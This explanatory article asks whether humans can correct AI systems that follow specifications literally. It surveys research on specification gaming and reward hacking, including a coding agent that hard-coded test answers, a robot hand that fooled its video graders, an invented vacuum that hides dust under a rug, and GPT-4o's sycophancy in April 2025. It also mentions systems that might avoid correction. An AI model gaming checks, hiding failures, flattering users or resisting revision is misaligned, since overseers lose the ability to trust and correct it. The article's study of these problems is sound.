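# Whether humans can correct AI systems that follow specifications literally

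## What does it mean to follow a specification literally, and how would people correct it?

An AI system needs a specification, which is a statement of what counts as success. It can be a sentence that a user types, a formula that awards points, or a set of automatic tests that a program has to pass. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines specification as the task of conveying to a machine learning system exactly what its designers would like it to do. This is fairly easy for picking the traffic lights out of a grid of photographs but hard for many other tasks. When it is hard, the system may satisfy the specification without producing what its author had in mind.

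Following a request literally can produce bad results, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and his food did too. Economists study a related difficulty, the principal–agent problem, in which one person hands a task to another whose understanding or incentives differ from their own. With machines, a seemingly obvious remedy is to check the results and rewrite the specification when they are bad. Whether that is enough depends partly on what the system does with a specification, and people use the word "literal" for more than one thing it might do.

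### Three specifications and what they left out

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use one example throughout *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*. An online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and its owner asks a coding agent (a language model that edits and runs software by itself) to add a module that retries the payment. The instruction is sensible, but anyone who reads the shop's request logs can see that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, with only the reply lost, so an agent that does exactly what the owner wrote will charge people twice. Liu and colleagues distinguish the stated requirements, which the owner wrote down, from the true requirements, which include charging each order once.

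The owner did not know that this mattered until customers paid twice. So the intended outcome has to mean what a person wants, or would want after seeing the consequences, whether or not they wrote it down. Such gaps are common. Liu and colleagues found that in 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents, 56% of the opening instructions lacked requirements that later proved necessary.

A reward function is a more formal specification. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out many behaviours, and training strengthens the ones that earn more points under a formula called the reward function. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) recounts an experiment in which researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom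 face and was much easier than stacking. A fuller reward would have included two more conditions that are easy to forget: the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block.

Programmers also use test suites, which are sets of automatic checks that they run on their code. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a written description of a program and a visible set of tests, and kept a second set hidden. For a database, the visible tests check selecting, joining and grouping records separately. The hidden tests combine these operations in a single query, which the written description also requires. One agent, asked to build a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form that a computer can run), produced 2,900 lines that amount to a lookup table of the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues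 measure how far an agent has gone astray by subtracting its pass rate on the hidden tests from its pass rate on the visible ones. They need the hidden tests because every leading agent gets close to full marks on the visible ones.

The height of a block's underside and the pass rate on a set of tests are both proxies, measurable stand-ins for an intended outcome. People use proxies because the outcome itself is hard to measure. Proxies work tolerably well until a person or a training process optimizes hard for them. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine an office cleaning robot whose success normally rises with the amount of bleach it uses. If the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Economists know this as Goodhart's law, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a formal account of which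 proxies are vulnerable to it.

### Two things that people call literal

The shop's double charges and the flipped Lego block came about in different ways, though both look like a machine following its instructions too literally.

Following a specification literally means treating it as complete. The agent in the shop example does this when it carries out the words and infers nothing further. Liu and colleagues define this formally. Write R for the true requirements, S for those the user has stated so far, and E for the agent's working estimate of what the task requires. The work succeeds only if every requirement in R is met. An agent executes an instruction literally when E equals S throughout a round of work, so that nothing it reads in the project's files or records adds to its estimate. How much of R it satisfies then depends on how much of R the user has already stated.

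Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human–robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that she had often got stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stalled in the street. The car was avoiding a moving object, as it was programmed to, but the object was something like a plastic bag in the wind. The car stalled because its programmers had not made an exception for harmless objects, not because it was searching for a loophole.

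The Lego arm is an example of what Krakovna and colleagues call specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. It is usually called reward hacking when the specification is a reward or a score. Another of their examples is a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the boat to finish the course quickly and gave it extra points for hitting green blocks along the way. Training produced a boat that went round in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again. The training process had compared many ways of scoring and kept the one that earned the most points, even though it did not help the boat finish the course.

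Literal following leaves the gaps in a specification where the author left them, and the damage depends on how often the cases the author forgot happen to arise. A system that games its specification searches for those gaps. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would have missed, so a small error in the reward matters more as the algorithm improves. There is no obvious reason why failures like the stalled car should get worse in the same way.

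A specification can differ from what people want even if no search has found the difference. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports on simulated humanoid robots trained with standard rewards for walking and crawling. Nine of the 67 trained policies (a policy determines how the robot behaves) earned more than three quarters of the available reward, and the two researchers who rated them judged all nine unnatural. To check that this was not a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards, the other rocked in place, and both earned comparable rewards.

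A system can also game a specification through understanding rather than blind search. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) says that to exploit a loophole in an instruction, an agent has to represent its own goals, infer the other party's, recognise that the two are incompatible, and spot the ambiguity in the wording. If a user asks for "some" of a thing and plainly means several, handing over one is only superficially a literal answer. A system that does this on purpose has inferred a good deal beyond the words. The boat made no inference about what its designers wanted, but the two kinds of gaming may look alike to the person who receives the result.

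The lookup-table compiler shows why the terms should be kept separate. The agent had both a written description and tests. Following the description literally would have meant building a compiler, but the agent produced a lookup table that satisfied only the tests, the part of the specification that was scored.

### The revision cycle

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) explains why the first specification usually has to be revised. Designers choose a reward that leads to the right behaviour in the situations they have thought of, and the system then encounters others. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes how an engineer working on a self-driving car revises its reward. She starts with one that works in a handful of traffic scenes. When she finds a scene where it produces bad driving, she adds that scene to her collection and writes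 a new reward that works in all of them. This can continue after the car is on the road. At every stage, the car acts as if the current reward were correct.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives the same loop in general form (propose a reward, train, evaluate the behaviour, revise, repeat) and mentions its unofficial name among researchers, "graduate student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. It applies equally to written instructions and tests, and one turn of it is a revision cycle:

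- Specify: someone writes down what counts as success.
- Act: the system works to that specification, in a simulation or in the world.
- Observe: people see what came of it.
- Revise: they change the specification, and the system starts again.

Observation is the step people most easily take for granted. The user sees a consequence, such as a customer charged twice, and has to work back from it to the missing requirement. In Liu and colleagues' model, a literal follower learns of a missing requirement only after delivering work that visibly violates that requirement. Correction therefore requires at least one bad result for each gap, or for each group of gaps that a single result reveals. He and Dragan try to bring these failures out in the laboratory, using a method that searches for scenes where the current reward is likely to fail and shows them to the designer before the car drives anywhere.

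The cycle time runs from the start of a bad result until a revised specification takes effect. It includes detection, diagnosis, rewriting and rollout, and any one of these can take up most of it.

Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, note that recognising bad behaviour is often easier than defining good behaviour. Most people can tell when a car is going too fast, for example, even though few could write a complete reward function for driving. Their system assumes that the user can recognise bad behaviour on sight. It shows the user the runs that score best under the current reward, since these are a sensible place to look for gaming. The user marks the bad stretches and can explain what was wrong with them. A second model learns to predict these marks, and the next round of training penalises behaviour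 that resembles the marked stretches.

### A vacuum cleaner in three rounds

The standard teaching example comes from a textbook chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, in which Russell and Norvig (1995) suggest judging a vacuum-cleaning agent by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They warn in a footnote that some clever agent is bound to bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up. In a later edition of the chapter, the agent dumps its collected dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. The invented example that follows extends this to a household whose vacuum cleaner keeps adjusting its behaviour to raise its score.

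In the first round, the specification gives the machine one point for each gram of dust that enters its bag. After some days of trial and error, the machine learns to empty its bag on the carpet and collect the same dust again. The owner comes home to a grey carpet and sees at once what has happened. Her carpet has been dirty for an afternoon. She changes the rule to count only dust that has not been in the bag before.

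That rule stops the dumping, but it also rewards the machine only for collecting fresh dirt, and a tidy house has little of it. So in the second round the machine rolls out through the garden door each morning, comes back with soil on its wheels, and vacuums up the soil as it falls off. The owner takes a week to notice, because the floor is clean by evening. Her rule blocked only the trick she had seen and didn't measure what she wanted, which was a clean floor. Russell and Norvig had noted that a clean floor is harder to measure than a weight of dirt, which is why people measure the dirt. She now follows the later edition's advice to base the measure on what one wants in the environment, and awards a point for every clean square of floor at every moment, using a camera on the ceiling to check.

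In the third round the score is perfect within a day and stays there. The machine is pushing the dust under the rug.

This round also has precedents. Amodei and colleagues imagined an office robot that earns reward when it sees no messes, so it covers them with something opaque or closes its eyes. Krakovna and colleagues describe a real case from 2017, in which people judged by video whether a simulated robot hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it looked like it was grasping the object.

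The dust under the rug is a hidden failure, meaning a bad result that the people checking the system do not recognise as bad from what they can observe. The owner sees a clean floor in the camera's picture, so they do not revise the specification. Now suppose the dust holds damp and the boards underneath rot. Once somebody lifts the rug, a better specification will get the dust out, but the rot is irreversible harm because the new specification will not restore the boards.

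The machine did not interfere with the owner's changes in any of the rounds, but a machine whose score drops whenever she opens the settings panel could learn to avoid her when she comes looking for it. A system's readiness to let people stop it or change its objective is usually called corrigibility.

For correction to make literal following safe, then, five things have to hold:

1. The harm of one round is bearable. People can live with, and preferably undo, whatever happens before the new specification is in force. The mathematician Norbert Wiener was already warning in 1960 that machines might act too fast for people to step in.
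2. Someone notices. A person who can change the specification sees the result and recognises it as bad.
3. The revision fixes the rule and not only the reported instance. The owner failed at this when she banned old dust. Coding agents fail at it too: Liu and colleagues found that an agent would often repair the one fault a user had complained of and leave the rule behind it unmet.
4. The system does not game the new specification in turn. Paying for a clean floor was the right rule, and the camera that stood in for it still left room under the rug.
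5. The system accepts the change. It neither prevents people from revising the specification nor carries on with the old one.

A single failure is enough to break the scheme, though failures are easier to handle in some systems than in others. Amodei and colleagues thought in 2016 that the relatively simple systems of the day mostly worked well enough. If an advertising system fell into an obviously broken feedback loop, its owners could catch the fault in testing or replace the system, and they would lose some revenue for a while. Amodei and colleagues expected worse problems from more complicated rewards and from agents that act over longer timescales, and added that such faults often go undetected inside a larger system.

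The kind of literalness also matters. A system that only carries out the words does not look for ways around the latest wording, so condition 4 matters little, and a request to stop is just another instruction. The system still has to meet conditions 1 to 3. Condition 4 matters fully for a system being trained to raise a score, because every revision gives the search a new target.

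## Why might noticing and revising be enough?

People who use software meet all five conditions on an ordinary working day. When a spreadsheet formula adds up the wrong column, someone sees that the total is absurd and fixes the formula. Users don't expect the spreadsheet to guess which column they meant. The case for correction is that people can manage a literal AI system in much the same way, and would lose something if the system began to guess.

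### Knowing what the system is working from

In the online shop example, a literal coding agent works only from the words the owner typed. Because she wrote them, she can work out what the agent will aim at and, if she thinks to ask, what it will leave out. When customers complain about double charges, she can look for a missing requirement. She can then add one sentence telling the agent to check whether the first payment attempt went through before retrying. Her other requirements stay the same.

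An agent that fills gaps with its own guesses might have read the request logs and avoided the double charge. But when such an agent makes a mistake, the cause could be the owner's wording or a guess she never saw. If she rewords the instruction, the guess may also change in a way she didn't foresee.

A literal agent also leaves decisions, and the blame for them, with its owner, whereas an agent that departs from an instruction because of its own view of what she really wants is making a decision that was hers. This matters more when several people share a specification. They can read it, argue about it and keep a record of who changed what, which is hard to do with a guess formed inside a model.

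Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist whose checkers program improved with practice, made this argument very confidently in *Science* in September 1960. He was answering Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), which four months earlier had attacked the assumption that humans can always interfere with a machine and change its policy. Samuel replied that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. In the passage preserved in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer also specified. Apart from occasional malfunctions, he argued, a machine's output comes only from what people put in. He had not changed his mind two decades later. In draft comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called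 Wiener's later fears largely unjustified and complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings".

If Samuel is right, every bad result traces back to something a person specified, and a person can specify something else. The flipped Lego block fits this account, since the researchers had rewarded the height of the block's underside and could change that reward. But his argument about where behaviour comes from fits a program written line by line better than a language model. The developers of a language model choose its training data and rewards, but they don't write the rules it learns in training.

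### What developers say about their own models

Two leading developers have described recent models as more literal than earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (April 2025) says the company trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more closely and more literally than its predecessors, which inferred more of what the user intended. OpenAI presents this as an advantage for anyone correcting the model, saying that a single firm and clear sentence is "almost always sufficient" to fix unexpected behavior.

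Much of the guide's advice on repairing a prompt (the text that tells the model what to do) resembles advice on debugging a program. It tells developers to look for instructions that are wrong, conflicting or incomplete, and then add examples of what they want. When two instructions conflict, GPT-4.1 tends to follow the one nearer the end of the prompt, and people can learn to use this tendency. Small edits can also have large effects. In OpenAI's internal tests on SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, adding three short reminders (keep going until the problem is solved, use the tools instead of guessing, plan before each step) raised the model's score by close to 20%.

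The drawback is that prompts tuned for other models may stop working, because GPT-4.1 infers unwritten rules less readily than its predecessors did. Anthropic gave a similar warning when it announced Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Earlier Claude models had read instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, but Opus 4.7 took them literally. Old prompts therefore sometimes produced unexpected results, and Anthropic told users to re-tune them.

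Revision has drawbacks even here. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) advises people to state their intent, constraints and test of success in the first message, because clarifying a vague request over many turns tends to use more computation and sometimes gives worse results. It adds that Opus 4.7 handles ambiguity better than its predecessor. A model that uses stated intent and copes with ambiguity isn't strictly a literal follower, so "literal" in these announcements describes a difference of degree.

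These are companies' statements about their own products, addressed to customers who want to get work done. OpenAI gives no figures to support "almost always". It also cautions that language models are nondeterministic, meaning that the same prompt can produce different answers, and it tells developers to test whether each change has helped. The claim is believable for work where mistakes are easy to fix, such as when a programmer reads the output a few minutes later, dislikes it, edits a line and runs it again. A great deal of work is like this.

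### Trial and repair

A broader version of the argument is that engineers usually make technology safe by building it, finding out why it fails, and changing the design or the rules for using it, rather than by foreseeing every fault. After an air crash, investigators use the wreckage and flight recorders to trace the cause to a part or procedure, which manufacturers and airlines then change in other aircraft of the same type. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that this method will cover the most dangerous cases in AI, but he grants that it works in most fields. On this view, a faulty first specification is normal for a young technology, and people would never have had aeroplanes if they had insisted on getting everything right the first time.

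OpenAI has turned this argument into a policy it calls iterative deployment. It releases systems in stages, watches what happens when people use them, and applies the lessons to the next system. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the company's reasoning. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) to arrive as a sudden jump from toy problems to world-changing systems. If it does, developers can prepare only by treating today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did when it at first declined to release GPT-2, an early language model. The company now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. In that case, the current system is the best available source of lessons about the next one. Releasing it helps with safety because real use reveals threats and failures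 that laboratory tests miss and gives society time to adapt.

OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. It says that if a future model's risks outweigh its benefits, it may limit the model to trusted users or restricted settings, or release tools the model has developed instead of the model itself.

The phrase "iterative deployment" was still in use at the end of 2026, but more of the process now happens before a model's public release. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI wrote that its experience with a new model had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", by which it meant limited use inside the company. OpenAI argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so testers also need close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene and the ability to pause a model or roll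 it back.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that older safety frameworks had dealt mainly with releasing finished models. According to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*, he added that OpenAI now prepares a "safety case", an explicit assessment of the risks, before certain training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable.

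Altman reaffirmed OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment at the New York Times's DealBook conference on 18 November. He said that facing reality is the only way the company knows to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report based on the newspaper's coverage. He also said that if companies treated the next four years like the last four, it "would be very bad", as quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same day, divides the work into three stages. Researchers first contain a model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Staff then test its alignment and monitor it closely during internal use. When OpenAI releases the model to the public, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

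Twelve days later, the company went further and proposed a standard for the whole industry. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that developers would have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Learning from use remains part of the policy, but under this proposal a developer could no longer rely on it alone to justify passing the next threshold.

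### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of this kind of correction began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started to roll out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update was supposed to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective, but it made the model sycophantic. GPT-4o flattered people, agreed with them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

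The company's second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what had changed. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes the resulting model. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, changed how memory was used, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

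A thumbs-up is a proxy for having helped somebody, and people sometimes click it because an answer pleased them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models in general as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them instead of giving better answers. So the sycophancy was specification gaming rather than literal following, much like the boat that went round in circles. As with the lookup-table compiler, the written part of the specification was sound. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the rewards didn't give that rule enough weight.

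OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B result offers limited reassurance because these tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same sort of feedback that the update had trained the model to win. None of OpenAI's launch evaluations tracked sycophancy specifically. Experienced staff also chat with each new model before release. Some of them said that this one felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good results and decided to launch.

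*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, recounts that users soon complained. OpenAI had been monitoring feedback since the rollout finished on Friday, and by Sunday 27 April it knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The cycle time was therefore about three days to a partial remedy and five to a full one, and more than half of it was spent on detection. OpenAI could act before it had a full diagnosis because it still had the previous model to restore.

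OpenAI's longer-lasting revisions came afterwards and mostly concerned how it checks its models. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testers' judgments. It planned an early trial phase for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates. It was also revising its use of feedback to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found OpenAI's first post thin, compared the second to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

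Several of the five conditions clearly held. OpenAI was able to change the system by replacing the model, which ran on its own servers. People noticed the fault because such heavy flattery is easy to spot in one's own chats, though OpenAI might have caught it before launch if it had listened to its testers.

Most people only had to endure a few days of flattery, which was bearable. This is less certain for people who were already in trouble. The DeepLearning.AI item, citing Bloomberg, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger. If someone with a real eating disorder got such a reply, the rollback would have come too late to protect them. OpenAI acknowledges the risk to mental health, but neither of its posts estimates how many people were harmed.

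There is less evidence on the two remaining conditions. Restoring the old model removed this instance of sycophancy. OpenAI's new tests and new use of feedback were meant to address the rule behind it, but they were still mostly plans in early May 2025. The episode also doesn't show whether a model would have learned to exploit a revised reward, because OpenAI had gone back to a version it already knew.

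### What the argument takes for granted

The same approach can work for other systems only if the harm is again small enough for people to bear. Altman accepts this limit. According to Dnews' *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν επιμένει να πάρουμε το ρίσκο με την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report of his October 2026 interview with Politico, he argued that the world should tolerate some bad outcomes for the sake of AI's benefits, but he excluded truly catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control over AI. A developer who follows this policy has to be able to tell which kind of risk a system carries before releasing it.

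The policy also depends on gradual progress. The current system's faults have to be similar enough to the next one's for the lessons to apply, and serious failures have to appear first as minor ones. Somebody then has to recognise the minor failures and reach a person who can change the specification and is willing to do so when the numbers look good and competitors are about to release their own models.

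People revising a system need something better to change it to. OpenAI had a previous version that most users had been content with, but a system doing a job for the first time may have no such version. In that case, someone has to work out what the specification lacked and express it in a form that the system won't learn to exploit during training. Samuel's description of a machine without a will also has to remain accurate enough that the system doesn't resist when somebody edits its specification or switches it off.

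## How well does revision work when failures are visible and cheap?

Revision should work best when a person can see every failure, loses nothing by it, and is working with a system that accepts each new instruction. Liu and colleagues tested coding agents under nearly these conditions in October 2026, in the study that supplied the online shop example. Complaints from a simulated owner helped every strong model. But after three complaints, agents that followed instructions literally still fell far short of what the same models achieved in one attempt with a complete specification.

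### Two routes to a missing requirement

Liu and colleagues treat each of the true requirements, R, as a yes-or-no test r of the finished work x, and multiply the answers (1 for yes, 0 for no):

U(x) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × rₙ(x)

A single 0 makes the whole product 0, so a checkout that retries perfectly and charges people twice has failed.

The shop owner's stated requirements, S, grow as she learns more, so a subscript marks the round. S₀ is what she understood when she wrote her first instruction. When a delivery fails in round k, she sees a consequence, such as a customer who has paid twice. Her understanding then moves from Sₖ to Sₖ₊₁, and her next instruction reflects the change. Liu and colleagues call this the user-mediated route, and it is the only one available to an AI that follows instructions literally.

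On the agent-driven route, the agent finds the requirement itself, for example by reading the shop's request logs, before any customer pays twice.

### Withholding most of the specification

Liu and colleagues' benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, some of which are machine-learning experiments. Each task has five requirements that a program can check. The researchers started with fully specified tasks and used AI agents to rewrite them. In the rewritten tasks, the opening instruction comes from an owner who knows only part of what is needed and may be wrong about causes. Human experts then reviewed and repaired the results. The opening instruction covers none of the five requirements in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. An agent can discover the rest from the project's code and records, or by running experiments.

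After each delivery, a hidden program checks the five requirements. If any fail, it picks the highest-priority failure and looks up a prewritten description of what a person would notice when using the work. A language model playing the owner turns this into a message. It is told to describe what it saw and how that hurts the project, without listing requirements it has not observed. The agent can deliver four times, so it gets at most three of these messages.

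Liu and colleagues ran each model in three conditions. In the literal condition, they told the agent to treat the owner's messages as the complete specification and to leave other defects alone, even where fixing them would improve the project. In the partial condition, they gave the agent the same opening instruction but told it to treat that instruction as evidence and investigate. In the full condition, they gave it all five requirements in writing, and it delivered once. The table gives the percentage of the 64 tasks in which each model met all five requirements.

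| Model | Literal, first delivery | Literal, after four | Partial, first delivery | Partial, after four | Full, one delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 39.1 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |

Under literal following, GPT-5.6-Sol went from two completed tasks to nine, compared with 41 with the full specification. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from 12 to 25, compared with 52.

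This measure is strict, because work that meets four out of five requirements counts as a failure. Liu and colleagues also report the share of individual requirements met. Under literal following, three complaints raised GPT-5.6-Sol's share from 31.9% to 48.8%. With the full specification it met 88.8%, so the complaints closed about 30% of the gap. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash they closed about 41%.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 12 tasks at its first literal delivery, which is odd because no opening instruction covers more than two requirements. Competent code may often satisfy requirements that nobody has mentioned, or the model may not have been as literal as it was told to be. Either way, a strictly literal system would probably have done worse.

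The averages also combine two kinds of task with very different results. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash doubled its literal successes on software, from 12 to 24 of 40 tasks. On research it went from none to one of 24, though it completed 13 with the full specification. Liu and colleagues suggest that an unstated software requirement tends to show up when the agent runs something. Missing a research requirement about controls or budgets doesn't cause a crash, so the agent has to find the requirement by reading the records.

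### Why a complaint often fails to fix the fault

Liu and colleagues tracked what happened to each requirement after the owner complained that the work had violated it. The figures come from the partial condition, where agents were free to investigate, so literal agents may do worse. The eight strong models fixed 45% of the reported requirements at the next delivery and 15% at the one after, but left the remaining 40% unfixed at both. In some of these cases the models may have run out of deliveries, since a fault reported after the third delivery gets only one more try. Difficulty doesn't explain most of the unfixed requirements, because the same models met 84% of them when they had the requirement in writing.

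Part of the explanation is that a complaint describes one instance, while a requirement is a rule. One task involves a program that collects data from many sites through a shared pool of connections. The owner's complaint is that a response ended without the program returning its connection to the pool, which could eventually leave later sites unvisited. The rule covers much more:

- The program must close a response exactly once, whether it finishes reading it, fails partway or gives up.
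- It must never read from a response after closing it.
- It must raise an error if anything tries to read a used-up response again.

An agent that closes the connection in the reported case has dealt with the complaint. If it then writes a test that repeats that case, the test will pass.

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs from the partial condition and found that this was the main fault in only 11 of them. In 25, the agent made up its own rule where the project documented a different one, and defended that rule from one delivery to the next. In another 21, the agent replayed the project's records and its replay printed the violation, but the agent never acted on the result. Vague complaints are therefore only part of the problem, since in nearly half of these runs the agent had better evidence available than the complaint and didn't use it.

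The order of the complaints also matters. In one task, an owner called Marek wants a nightly check of whether his company's services still match their declared settings, but he states only one of the five requirements. GPT-5.6-Luna, which was free to investigate, met one requirement in its first delivery, then three, four and finally all five in later ones. When Marek complained about duplicate records, the model adopted the project's own definition of a record instead of just removing the duplicates. This change also satisfied a requirement he never mentioned.

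GPT-5.6-Sol received two messages about Marek's records. It removed the first symptom, but another symptom of the same fault appeared, and the model then delivered unchanged work twice. Because that fault stayed at the top of the list, Marek never complained about the others. GPT-5.6-Luna met none of the requirements in four literal deliveries. It failed even the one Marek had stated, because the details were in the project's files.

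### Counting the rounds

Suppose a specification is missing four requirements, each failed delivery reveals one of them, and the agent always fixes what it is told about. The first four deliveries fail, each for a different reason, and the fifth succeeds. In general, m missing requirements lead to m failed deliveries. If the online shop takes two days to get from a bad result to a new version, its customers put up with a faulty checkout for eight days.

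Repairs are less reliable than that. If the agent has a 45% chance of fixing each reported fault at the next delivery, and the chances are independent, it has a 0.45⁴ chance of finishing on the fifth delivery, or about 4%. If it fixes 60% of faults within two tries, its chance of finishing rises to 0.60⁴, or about 13%, but the work may take nine deliveries. Assuming independence is a simplification, since GPT-5.6-Luna fixed two things at once for Marek and GPT-5.6-Sol got stuck on one.

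The same arithmetic shows that the benchmark is hard for literal agents by design. When requirements are revealed one at a time, four deliveries are enough only if the opening instruction leaves out at most three requirements, as it does in 11% of the tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol's 14.1% is close to that. A literal agent with ten deliveries might do much better, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

### What happens in real coding sessions

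People working with coding agents usually get more than three chances to point out problems. Liu and colleagues analysed 100 recorded sessions before building their benchmark, and these averaged 17 user turns each. They found that 56% of the opening instructions were incomplete. They also examined the useful requirements that users added later. An agent could have inferred 52% of these from information already in the session, such as an error message. The other 48% had to come from the user, so even an agent that overlooked nothing would still have needed correction.

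*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public software projects. Users corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. They kept only 59.4% of the agents' code in what they finally saved to the project. Yet 87.5% of sessions got a success rating of at least 50 out of 100. This is the best evidence here in favour of revision, because it suggests that people who often have to correct coding agents still mostly end up with something they can use.

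A language model gave these ratings, but they were similar to human ratings of a sample of 100 sessions. The developers also chose to have their sessions logged, so they were probably keener than most. When the agent wrote nearly all of the code, users kept more of its work (65.0%). Baumann and colleagues can't tell whether this was because the code suited the task better or because users checked it less carefully.

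Liu and colleagues used a language model as the owner, and language models are imperfect substitutes for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and complained less when things went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

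In Liu and colleagues' study, the model playing the owner worked from a tighter script. When they regenerated 30 of its messages five times each and checked the results by hand, 96% conveyed exactly what the owner had observed. This shows that the model follows its script, but a real owner might behave differently. She might complain about three things at once, or find the cause herself in the logs. She might also fail to notice the double charges for a month, which can't happen in the benchmark because the owner sees a consequence of every violation. The study is a new preprint with only 64 tasks, so its exact percentages matter less than the large gap between the literal and full conditions, which appears in all eight strong models.

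### Repairing a reward function from feedback

A coding agent can read a complaint directly, but when the specification is a reward function, someone has to turn the complaint into numbers. Researchers have tried to automate that step.

In ITERS, an early example from 2023, users mark bad stretches of behaviour and can explain each mark by pointing to a feature of the situation or to particular actions, or by writing a short rule. ITERS then generates 10,000 variants of the marked stretch, keeping what the user pointed to and randomising the rest. It uses these variants to train a model that predicts the user's marks. A number, λ, sets how heavily the predicted marks count relative to the original reward.

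Gajcin and colleagues tried this on three rewards, each missing one penalty. In a small grid world, the agent gained a point for reaching a goal and lost one for each step forward, but turning had no penalty, so it spun on the spot. A simulated car had no penalty for changing lanes, and a stock-buying agent had none for deliveries. With a suitable λ, all three learned to behave much like agents trained on the correct reward. This took an average of 3 marked stretches in the grid world, about 4 for the stock-buying agent and about 123 for the car. Low values of λ often left the fault in place, and in the grid world the highest value worked more slowly than a middle one.

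Gajcin and colleagues say the car needed so many marks because it could weave between lanes in many different ways. The kind of explanation probably mattered as well. In the other two tasks, the feedback identified the offence (four turns in a row, more than five orders in a week), but for the car it identified only the sideways position. A user who can state the rule has already done what Liu and colleagues' agents had difficulty doing. No users took part in the tests by Gajcin and colleagues, who simulated feedback that marked exactly the behaviour they knew to be wrong.

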